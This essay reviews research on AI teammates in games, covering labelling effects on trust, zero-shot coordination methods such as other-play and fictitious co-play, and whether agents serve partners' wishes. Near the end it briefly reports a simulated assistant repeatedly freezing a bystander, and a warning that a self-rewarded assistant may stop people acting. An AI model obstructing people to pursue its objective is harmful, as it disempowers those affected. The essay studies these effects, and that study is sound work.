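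Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues collected their data between December 2017 and January 2018, months before DeepMind announced its survey result, so a change in attitudes to AI is unlikely to explain a difference between the two results. But the games are very different. Teammates in Capture the Flag win or lose together, so a player who holds back mostly hurts their own chances, and they would have to dislike machines strongly to leave a flag undefended for that reason.

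The bias may also be more general. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes research by Fabian Dvorak and colleagues with more than 3,000 people and five kinds of two-player economic game. These games, too, are about dividing money with a stranger, so they provide little evidence about players who already share a goal.

A recent experiment with larger groups found no such bias. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) formed groups of three people and one bot, and labelled the bot either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. For each token contributed, a player got back only 0.375 tokens, although the group as a whole gained.

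Average contributions among the 236 people in the analysis differed by 0.4 tokens between the two conditions. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3.75 tokens lower with the AI label to 2.95 higher, which rules out a large effect. Ratings of trust, fairness and group cohesion did not differ significantly either.

Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label made no difference because participants saw only the group's total. Two other people were contributing to the same pot, so participants could not tell what the bot had contributed. In a two-player Capture the Flag team, however, players can attribute any capture they did not make to their only teammate, so a label can more easily affect what they think of that teammate.

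### Credit and blame

*Are artificial team-mates scapegoats in computer games* (2011) describes a qualitative study in which 16 people played a team game with human and AI teammates, sometimes mistaking one for the other. Players assigned credit and blame differently depending on whether they believed a teammate was human or artificial, and this belief led them to misjudge the teammate's skill. The study makes a bias plausible, but it was small and did not measure the effect, so it cannot show how large the bias is.

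In the shared-pot experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, most people in the groups with an AI label thought the AI had contributed to the group's success and said they would not blame it for failures. This is some evidence against scapegoating, but the AI's choices were hidden, which makes it easy to be lenient. People might be less forgiving of a teammate they see drop the flag.

Telling players which teammates were machines might have affected the credit they gave DeepMind's agents more than the blame. Teams with an FTW agent probably won most of their matches against people and lost mainly to pairs of agents, so their human members had few defeats to blame on the agent. But players could have given the agent less credit for a win if they knew it was a machine, because fast, accurate play is impressive from someone who might be human, while people may expect a computer to aim well.

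The participants in the shared-pot experiment also saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate. This view could particularly affect ratings of how "collaborative" an agent is. If the players had known what the FTW agents were, some might have shared Mark Riedl's objection to calling them collaborators and rated them lower, even if they thought the agents were excellent to play with.

### Replacing a human teammate with a machine

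In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) studied coordination by replacing human teammates with an AI player that behaved differently from them. According to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), 110 two-person teams played twelve rounds of a Nintendo game in which players collect ingredients for a recipe. Two teams shared each screen, and the four characters had to avoid bumping into one another. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams.

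Teams in which an AI replaced one person collected 8% less in the first round after the change than teams that kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone in the last. Yet the AI was the better player, collecting 7.5 ingredients per round alone, compared with 6.4 for the average person. If a team's score were just the sum of its members' solo scores, replacing an average person with the AI would have raised it from 12.8 to 13.9, or about 9%.

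Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that people were worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into teammates more often when an AI was on the team. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated in low- and medium-skilled teams, while highly skilled teams collected slightly more with an AI than before.

These results do not separate the effect of the machine from the effect of having a new partner. Teams that kept both members had practised together for six rounds, while the others had to get used to someone new. When Harvard Business Review asked whether any new partner would have caused the same disruption, Bruce Kogut pointed out that neighbouring all-human teams had also got worse. This shows that the disruption spread, but a new human player might have caused it too. To find out, the researchers would have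 needed a third group of teams in which another person replaced one member.

Most of this disruption would not carry over to DeepMind's tournament, because every teammate there was new, human or not. Players had also already experienced any difficulty in predicting the agents, which presumably lowered the ratings they gave. Telling them a teammate was an agent would not have made its moves harder to predict. It might even have helped, since a player who knew their partner was fast and always went for the flag could have stayed back to defend.

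The participants' opinions are more worrying for a teammate known to be a machine. Bonuses depended on the whole team's performance, yet 84% of those surveyed preferred playing with their human teammates. They trusted the AI little, and even less after playing with it. But these people had been playing a party game in the same room as their partners, and they lost that company when the AI took over. DeepMind's players could not talk to their human teammates, so they would have lost less company by playing with a machine.

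### AI squadmates in a commercial game

In 2026, the South Korean games company Krafton ran a public test of Ella, an openly artificial teammate, in PUBG: Battlegrounds, a commercial team shooter in which players fight to be the last ones alive. According to tbreak's *PUBG's New AI Teammate Is Live*, the test began on 17 June and was due to end on 1 July. Ella could collect equipment, fight, and take spoken or typed orders.

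TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* (2026) found that some players were curious in the early reception, but more were mystified or scathing, and it reported complaints that Ella talked too much. TechRadar's writer was also unimpressed, but was judging from a short demonstration video, as some of the players may have been. Their reactions were more to the idea of an AI teammate than to playing with one, so they are relevant to the effect of a label but a poor guide to how players felt after a few matches.

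Krafton had far more data from people who had played. Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* reports that more than 1,000 people played about 40,000 matches with development versions of the teammate. Krafton had tried to score the versions with a formula that combined measurements of their speech and actions, but the testers ranked them quite differently, so the company adjusted the formula to match their rankings. The article does not compare the teammate with human ones, and the public test could not easily provide that comparison either, because everyone in that mode had an AI partner.

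Pal (2026), in *Gaming against AI could make you more confident with real teammates*, describes research that found AI opponents in the same game increased playing time by 50% and encouraged people to team up with friends. Players may enjoy practising against machines and still want human teammates.

### Which way a label would have moved the rating

Labelling the agents as machines would probably have lowered their collaboration rating relative to the human players' rating. In the two experiments that kept the teammate's behaviour the same and measured people's opinions of it, participants thought better of the teammate they believed was human. Participants in one of the two were asked about cooperation. The shared-pot experiment did not fit this pattern, but it hid what each member did. The evidence is weaker on how much the rating would have fallen, because none of these experiments involved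 a teammate as far above human ability as the FTW agents.

Some of the effect may already be in DeepMind's result, because players could guess. Suppose that believing a teammate is a machine lowers its rating by b points, whatever it really is. The agents' average then changes relative to the human average by:

change = −b × (a − h)

Here a is the share of agents that players took for machines, and h is the share of human teammates they took for machines. With accurate labels, a is 1 and h is 0, so the agents lose the full b points.

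When teammates aren't labelled, the agents' loss depends on how well players can guess which ones are machines. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants identified undisclosed AI teammates as AI only 30.8% of the time, and mistook human teammates for AI 27.6% of the time. At those rates, the agents would have lost only about 0.03b. The people who played with DeepMind's agents may have guessed better, since the agents reacted and aimed unusually well. If players had suspected 70% of the agents and 20% of their human teammates, half of the effect would already be in the published rating.

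Wehbe (2017) describes a blind study in which players often could not tell whether a teammate was human but still cared, and interviews suggested that believing they were playing with people could improve the experience. A player in DeepMind's study who enjoyed a match with a skilful teammate may have assumed it was a person and rated the agent more highly as a result.

A label might also have helped the agents. Players who knew that DeepMind had built some of their teammates might have wanted to please the researchers, or enjoyed the novelty. They might have forgiven a machine for behaviour that would seem rude in a person, such as shooting a teammate in the back. These effects could have offset part of the penalty, but there is little evidence that they would have outweighed it.

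Whether the agents would still have scored higher depends on the size of their lead, which is unknown. With a half-point lead on a five-point scale, for example, they would still be ahead after losing a further 0.3 points, but not after losing 0.6.

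## Does cooperation learned among machines carry over to human partners?

DeepMind's agents were useful teammates for people in Capture the Flag. In other games, agents that had learned in a similar way played very well with one another but much worse with people. One reason is that they had learned conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all partners choose it. For example, driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, as long as everyone drives on the same side.

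### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game for two strangers. Each pulls one of ten levers without knowing which the other will pull. If both pull the same lever, they score its value; otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9.

An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine levers, because both copies then score the maximum of 1 point. A second agent, trained separately, also settles on one of the nine, but probably a different one. When the two agents are paired, they match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If both had chosen the odd lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time.

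The odd lever is a good choice even for a player who has doubts about their partner. If the partner pulls it with probability q and otherwise pulls one of the other nine at random, the odd lever is worth 0.9q on average and any other lever is worth (1 − q)/9. The odd lever is therefore better whenever q is above about 11%.

Hu and colleagues proposed a training method, other-play, that leads agents to this choice. It looks for the policy that maximises

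J_OP = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ (phi) is a random relabelling of things that the rules treat alike. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. If one player always pulls a particular one of the nine, the partner is now equally likely to pull any of them, so the expected score is 1/9. Shuffling does not affect the odd lever, so the players still score 0.9 if they both always pull it.

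Training a larger group of agents together would not solve the problem, because they would all learn to pull the same lever and a newcomer still wouldn't know which one.

Researchers look for such conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs, a method called cross-play. In the card game Hanabi, Hu and colleagues found that one kind of self-play agent averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with its usual partner and 2.52 with agents from other runs. One of these agents hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Other-play, which shuffled the five colours during training, raised the cross-play score to 15.32.

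Other-play also helped with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, so scoring well with unfamiliar but closely related agents did not guarantee scoring well with people.

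### Why Capture the Flag is more forgiving

Teammates in Capture the Flag also have to choose between equally good arrangements, such as who attacks and who defends, but a mismatch hurts them much less than in the lever game. Suppose an agent captures eight flags in a match whatever its partner does, and the partner adds four if the two divide the work well but only one if they don't. With poor coordination, the team captures nine flags instead of twelve, and still wins if its opponents capture eight or fewer. The FTW agents beat people by wide margins, so they could coordinate quite poorly and still win.

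Human mistakes also affect an agent differently depending on whether a partner or an opponent makes them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) gives two small examples. In a contest, an agent that expects perfect play from its opponent chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In a game with a shared score, an agent that expects the same of its partner chooses a move that should earn 8, and gets 1 when the partner blunders. An FTW agent in a match with three people had one partner whose mistakes could hurt it and two opponents whose mistakes helped.

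### Overcooked with a model of human play

To study cooperation without opponents, Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both of them 20 points. In one of the five kitchens, Coordination Ring, the cooks share a narrow circular corridor. They can both go clockwise or both anticlockwise, but if they go in opposite directions, they block each other.

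The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The first trained by self-play, the second by population-based training, like the FTW agents, and the third with a neural network that had learned to imitate people from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and gave each of them one kind of agent as a partner in all five kitchens.

The agent trained with the human model scored higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It beat both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens, a person paired with it also scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

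The other agents seemed to fail because their conventions clashed with their partners'. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they usually kept to one direction and repeatedly bumped into the person until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited for soup from it while its partner filled the other.

These agents did worse with a simulated person than with real people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulation could not do. A decent score with people may therefore come partly from the people adapting to the agents.

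This was a weak test of DeepMind's approach because the population had only three agents, compared with 30 for FTW. Each agent also trained in a single kitchen, while the FTW agents constantly trained on new maps.

### Population play and partners of varied skill

In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind reported a larger test in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. One of their comparison methods, population play, trained 32 agents together in random pairs. They cite the FTW agents as an example of this method. Their version resembled the FTW training in its number of agents and changing partners, but it did not replace weak agents with copies of strong ones, match agents by skill or adjust their internal rewards.

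Their own method, fictitious co-play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play, which lets them arrive at different conventions. The researchers save three versions of each agent: before training, at half its final score, and after training. A new agent then trains with all 96 as partners. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The researchers had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with different agents, earning ten cents for every soup they served. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 3.4 soups per game. After every two games, people said which of the two partners they preferred.

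| Comparison | Soups served with people | People's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play and population play | More with fictitious co-play (p < 0.001) | Fictitious co-play (p = 0.011) |
| Fictitious co-play and human-model agent | More with fictitious co-play (p < 0.001) | Fictitious co-play (p = 0.047) |
| Human-model agent and population play | No significant difference | Human-model agent (p = 0.003) |

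Population play did not fail on score, but people liked it less than the human-model agent, probably because they had to do more of the adapting. The population-play agents strongly preferred one of the two pots, whereas people and the fictitious co-play agents used both about equally. One participant complained that some partners seemed to get "stuck" until they moved out of the partner's way.

As in the Hanabi studies, people compared agents only with other agents, so their preferences do not contradict DeepMind's survey.

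According to Strouse and colleagues, population play in games with a shared score encourages all the agents to play the same way. Once they settle on an approach that works, any agent that tries something else lowers everyone's score. In a competitive game, however, opponents can exploit a habit that everyone shares, so agents have more reason to keep changing.

Training with half-trained and untrained partners greatly improved the fictitious co-play agent. With a simulated person, it served 10.6 soups in a longer game, while a version trained only with fully trained partners served 4.7. With an untrained partner, they served 8.6 and 1.0 soups respectively. The version trained without weaker partners also did worse with real people. The FTW agents spent the last part of their training with teammates far better than most people, so these results suggest they should have been poor partners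 for beginners. They were still useful, which suggests that Capture the Flag was less demanding for them than the soup game would have been.

### What varied partners leave out

All the partners in fictitious co-play had the same goal, to serve as many soups as possible, but people may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of Overcooked with both onion and tomato soups, in which a person chose to cook only with tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

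Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that an agent's average score across a population can rise while it remains unable to work with some members. This objection also applies to the FTW agents, which DeepMind trained to win as often as possible on average. Li and Zhang's team developed a method that repeatedly looks for the partners that are hardest to work with and trains new agents to suit them. In a test, 130 people preferred the resulting agents to those from earlier methods.

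Another approach is to search deliberately for different conventions instead of relying on separate training runs to produce them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one such method, CoMeDi, with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Of the four agents, only CoMeDi had teams that beat the average score of people playing with an expert human partner, and the evidence for this was fairly weak (p = 0.045).

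### Unfamiliar situations

An agent can also fail with a stranger because the stranger leads it into situations it has never seen. This is a different problem from a clash of conventions. For example, if a person leaves plates on several counters, an agent that has only seen tidy counters may stop working, even though it could still make soup.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tried to separate the two causes. They collected situations that arose when separately trained agents played together, and started further self-play from them. This made the agents familiar with a wider range of situations, but they still never trained with one another, so they had no chance to agree on conventions.

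| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: cross-play | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts removed almost all of the gap in Forced Coordination, but only part of it in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Across the three kitchens where strangers had trouble, the gap shrank by a little more than half. Gessler and colleagues concluded that Overcooked was a poor test of coordination and built a harder version, in which players can't see everything and sometimes have to establish a convention during the game.

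DeepMind generated new maps throughout training, which helps explain the FTW agents' success with people. The agents learned to play from a very wide range of positions, so they were less likely than agents that knew only one map to be confused when a human teammate wandered off or dropped a flag in an odd place.

### Training in many kitchens

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suspected that an agent able to work in any kitchen might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, closer to those people use. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). They trained agents by self-play alone, but in kitchens generated at random from more than 10¹⁷ possible layouts. Eighty people then played with these and other agents, 40 in the Coordination Ring layout and 40 in Counter Circuit.

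People scored more with agents trained in varied kitchens than with fictitious co-play agents (p < 0.001), even though only the fictitious co-play agents had trained in the kitchen used for the test. Agents trained with a third method, E3T, scored higher still. E3T trains agents in a single kitchen with a partner that makes some random moves, and teaches them to predict what the partner will do.

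Yet people rated the agents trained in varied kitchens above E3T, finding them more adaptive and less frustrating. These agents also bumped into people less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the team lost some points because the agents got out of people's way. If so, the most popular partner and the highest-scoring one differed for much the same reason as in the game of drifting targets, where many people chose an agent that left the valuable targets to them.

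Combining varied kitchens with varied partners was difficult at first. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partner to their method, the cross-play score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the combination work in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a set of partners by self-play across many kitchens, saving early, middle and late versions, and then trained a new agent with them. This agent also had to predict the kitchen's state a moment later, which is hard without anticipating the partner's move.

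In the test, 73 people played with agents trained with six methods, including fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and self-play in varied kitchens. The new agents scored highest in both kitchens, though they had trained in neither. People also rated them the most adaptive and the least frustrating and obstructive. This is the best evidence so far that practice among machines can prepare an agent to cooperate with people in a game without opponents, although each person played only one short game with each kind of agent.

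Results from longer sessions are less encouraging. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes two Overcooked studies in which pairs of people improved from one game to the next as they worked out shared strategies, while the scores of people paired with an agent stayed level. An agent that is at first a better partner than a stranger may therefore not be better than a person someone plays with regularly.

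### Language models and written conventions

Agents that learn only by playing have to discover conventions for themselves. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they might already be able to predict what a person would expect. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in several small games, including a variant of the lever game.

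In one of these games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. If they have not agreed on what the light means, Bob will be wrong about half the time and the team will average zero points, whereas removing the wall guarantees 5.

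Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, interpreted "on" as the cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted it as the dog. Each model described its choice as the usual or natural one. Newer models were not consistently better, since GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

Models did much better when they could write and test a program to play the game for them. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues gave models two hours to write such programs for OvercookedV2 and told them the programs would have to work with independently written partners. Across six kitchens, programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged about 176 points when paired with programs from separate runs, compared with an average of about 43 for the best of four older methods in each kitchen. Some programs detected when a partner was not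 following a convention and switched to a different one.

To test whether such programs suit human habits, the researchers used stand-ins for people in Hanabi. These were bots from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which trained them to copy human players' moves in more than 147,000 games from a Hanabi website, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for drifting from the human style. Claude's programs averaged 19.3 points with the two-player bots, about the same as an Off-Belief agent's 19.7.

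Another bot follows written conventions that players on the website use. Paired with this bot, the Off-Belief agent scored only 5.2, and Claude's programs scored 14.9. When Chirra and colleagues gave Claude the written conventions, so that it no longer had to guess them, its score rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

These bots represent practised players from one community, whose conventions a casual player may not know. Unlike people, the bots also don't learn from game to game. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the programs would coordinate safely or effectively with people in real-world settings.

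### When cooperation is likely to carry over

The most useful thing to know about a task is probably how much a mismatch between the players' choices hurts their results. An agent can be valuable to a partner whose actions it predicts poorly if one capable player can make progress alone, but even a very skilled agent may achieve nothing if both players must make matching choices. It also helps if players can see each other's choices in time to change their own. Two cooks who meet in a corridor can turn round, but two people pulling levers discover a mismatch too late to correct it.

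Tests with people best support training agents in many settings and with partners who differ in skill and convention. The number of partners matters less if they have all learned together. When people rely on an arbitrary convention, an agent needs some information about it, from records of human play or from a written description.

Capture the Flag has many of the task features that help cooperation carry over to human partners, and DeepMind trained its agents on varied maps. Their partners varied less, since the 30 agents learned together and were mostly matched with others of similar skill. The agents' success with people therefore gives little reason to expect the same training to work in a game like Hanabi.

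Cross-play, which pairs agents that were trained separately, could show whether the FTW agents relied on conventions of their own. DeepMind could train two populations from scratch and compare teams from one population with equally skilled mixed teams, all against the same opponents. If the mixed teams won less often, the agents had learned habits that outsiders did not share, and human teammates probably lost some of the benefit of their teamwork too.

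## Did the agents cooperate with people, or with whoever was on their team?

Research on unfamiliar partners mostly tests whether an agent can work with a person, for example by keeping out of their way and coping with their mistakes. Cooperating can also mean giving weight to what the other person wants, even when this makes the team less likely to succeed. A parent playing doubles with a child may leave a ball for the child to hit, although the parent would be more likely to win the point. An agent could be very good at working with people without giving any weight to what they want, for example if it predicted a partner's every move and used the predictions only to win.

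The FTW agents' objective, their team's chance of winning, has no term for a teammate's enjoyment, wishes or interests.

### One player, two matches

Suppose Anna plays two matches with the same FTW agent, first as its teammate and then as its opponent. In the first match, she takes the enemy flag and runs back toward her base with an opponent chasing her. The agent tags the opponent, and Anna scores. If the opponent had tagged her first, the agent could have picked up the flag she dropped and carried it to their base.

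In the second match, Anna takes the flag of the agent's team. The agent tags her and returns the flag, and she has to start again from her own base.

Suppose Anna plays one match on an FTW agent's team and another against it. She wants to capture the flag in both, and the agent's policy is the same. But the agent's training rewarded captures by teammates and penalised captures by opponents, so it would have been rewarded for Anna's captures in the first match and penalised for them in the second. The same would be true if another FTW agent took her place, because the rewards depended on which team a player was on, not on whether the player was human.

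The agent's help in the first match is therefore not evidence of goodwill toward people, nor is its tag in the second evidence of hostility. Anna had agreed to a contest, and a human opponent would have tagged her too. Jaderberg and colleagues reported that the agents had higher win rates than strong human players "both as teammates and opponents", and a single objective accounts for both results.

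### When helping and winning come apart

As long as Anna only wants to win, her matches cannot show whether an agent gives any weight to her wishes. Testing that requires situations where helping her get what she wants makes winning less likely.

Suppose Anna is a novice who has never captured a flag and would love to. She is on her way to the enemy base, but the agent is already there. If it takes the flag itself, the team has a 90% chance of winning and Anna has a 10% chance of getting her capture. If it leaves the flag for her, the chances are 80% and 60%. An agent that gives her wish a weight of α (alpha) would maximise:

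chance of winning + α × chance that Anna gets her capture

Leaving the flag lowers the first term by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.5α, so it is the better choice if α is more than 0.2. In DeepMind's objective α is zero, so taking the flag is the better choice however little leaving it lowers the first term.

A player who wants to practise defending is a harder case to test. An FTW agent may well attack and leave her to guard the base, but that could simply be because dividing the work usually helps the team win. The informative matches are those in which she defends so badly that the team would do better if the agent took over. Researchers could privately ask some players to practise defence and others to try for captures, then see whether the agent left each player the job they wanted even when this lowered the team's chances. DeepMind published no test of this kind. McKee and colleagues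 could compare selfish agents with prosocial ones in Coins because the players' interests conflict in that game.

Anna also had no way to tell an FTW agent what she wanted. She could tell Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which can hold a conversation with its user, although its memory of an interaction is fairly short.

### Helping teammates in Honor of Kings

Yiming Gao and others at the games company Tencent have studied both kinds of cooperation in Honor of Kings, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy a crystal in each other's base. In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, people could send suggestions to their agent teammates, such as killing a dragon. Each agent estimated how much each current suggestion would add to its game rewards and acted on the most valuable one.

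Teams of one person and four agents won more often when the agents chose among the person's suggestions by value than when they ignored them. Players from the top 1% won 54% of their matches instead of 42%, and players from the top 30% won 37% instead of 23%. The agents acted on 73% of the stronger group's suggestions but only 61% of the other group's, probably because the stronger players had better ideas. The agents used people's plans as advice on how to win, so a player who simply wanted to fight the dragon could expect help only if the fight was worthwhile.

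A later experiment took into account other things that players want. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, first asked 30 experienced players to vote for up to five of their goals in a match. A high MVP score, which rates individual performance, got more votes than winning. The players also wanted to take part in team fights, achieve highlights such as double kills, and collect resources.

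The researchers started with Wukong, an existing agent trained to win, and added these four goals to its objective. In simulations, when they simply rewarded the agent whenever its human teammate did well, it followed the teammate around for the entire match and its team won far less often. The agent was getting credit for things the person would have achieved anyway.

To correct this, Gao and colleagues trained a network to estimate how well a person would do alongside the original agent. They then rewarded the new agent for the difference:

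human gain = what the person achieves after the agent's action − what the person would have achieved with the original agent

An agent gets no credit for standing near a player who can easily defeat a monster alone. If the agent leaves the player a monster that Wukong would have competed for, the gain is positive. The training combined this gain with the original objective of winning.

The same 30 players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, then played 20 matches each. Four agents joined each player against a fixed opposing team, and the players did not know which kind of agent they were playing with.

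| Average result | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with human-gain agents | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with human-gain agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Overall preference (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

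Both groups preferred the agents with which they won less, even though each win earned them $2 on top of the $5 they received per match. One player wrote that the human-gain agent "frequently helps me do what I want to do", while another said that Wukong often left them feeling isolated and undervalued.

It is uncertain whether teams win less often with the human-gain agents than with Wukong. If each group split its 300 matches equally between the two kinds of agent, the top 1% won 78 matches with Wukong and 70 with the human-gain agents, and the other group won 51 and 45. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. But the win rate also fell slightly in simulations with 10,000 games per agent, so teams probably do win slightly less often with the human-gain agents.

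The ratings may exaggerate the benefit, because the consent form told players that their agent teammates would help them achieve their individual goals. Wukong wasn't trained to do that, so some of its low ratings may reflect disappointment.

The preference scores can also be roughly compared with DeepMind's survey, because the scale described a 3 as "close to teaming up with human teammates". Wukong scored about 3 with the stronger players and lower with the others, although it could beat strong human players. No human teammates took part, so the players were comparing Wukong with their memories of other matches. Still, these scores are some evidence that a highly skilled agent trained to win does not automatically seem a better teammate than a person.

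The human-gain agents pursued the same four goals for everyone, based on how the group had voted, so they would have chased highlights even for a player who wanted a quiet match to practise in. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *CollabBench* that a high score is not enough for good collaboration, and give the example of a player who says "I was just there for the ride".

### Helping with a goal that only the person knows

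To help a particular person, an agent has to find out what that person wants. Researchers have studied this as an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. The reward at each step is:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the current situation, a_H and a_R are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ (theta) is the human's goal. The assistant cannot see θ and has to infer it from what the human does.

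In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft, where players build with blocks. The person has a plan of a house, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it takes the building further from it. If the assistant thinks a block belongs in a certain place with probability p, putting it there earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average. The assistant should therefore place the block only if it is more than 50% sure.

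A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to try out possible sequences of actions and choose a good one. The assistant trained with a simulated person, which combined planning with habits learned from 18 recorded building sessions by five people.

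In the test, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player, in random order. They knew nothing about the assistants. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After they had broken one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would remove others like them.

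This assistant would help two people with different plans in different ways, even in the same half-built house, whereas the FTW agents had the same definition of success for every teammate. But Laidlaw and colleagues assigned the houses, so the experiment tested whether the assistant could infer a task, not whether it could help someone build what they already wanted. The reward also counts only correct blocks, though someone who enjoys building might prefer an assistant that does less.

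Some of the comparison assistants received points only for their own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from acting so it can do the work itself. The original points in Quake III Arena create a mild version of this incentive, since a player earns slightly more for their own capture than for a teammate's.

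An assistant can also leave the important choices to the person without working out their goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a programming assistant to complete code only while the next part was predictable, and to stop where the programmer might go in several directions. This aims to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions influence what happens next. In a test with 18 people, 78% said they preferred this assistant to an ordinary one with a limit on the length of its suggestions (p = 0.015). It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary assistant, and people accepted a larger share of them.

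### People whom the objective leaves out

An agent that serves one person well may still get in the way of others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander on a small grid. The user and the bystander each walked to their own goals, and the assistant moved boxes to help the user. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on its abilities and objective.

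The 96% came from an assistant that tried to infer the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. In the layout that Yang and colleagues examined, it repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Its objective did not include harming or protecting the bystander. Anna's position in the second match is different, because stopping her from scoring is part of what the agent learned to do and part of the game she agreed to play.

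Yang and colleagues then tried an objective that gave the bystander's empowerment the same weight as the user's. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. All the people in these experiments were simulated and never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real bystanders would lose out. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes extending the idea to whole populations by combining everyone's power fairly in one objective.

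### When winning together is enough

If Anna only wants to win, a teammate that maximises the team's chance of winning already gives her what she wants from it. One that also tried to get her more captures might serve her worse. The players in an assistance game also share a reward, but the problem is difficult because the assistant does not know what earns it. In Capture the Flag the rules define winning, so if that is all Anna wants, her teammate has no hidden goal to discover.

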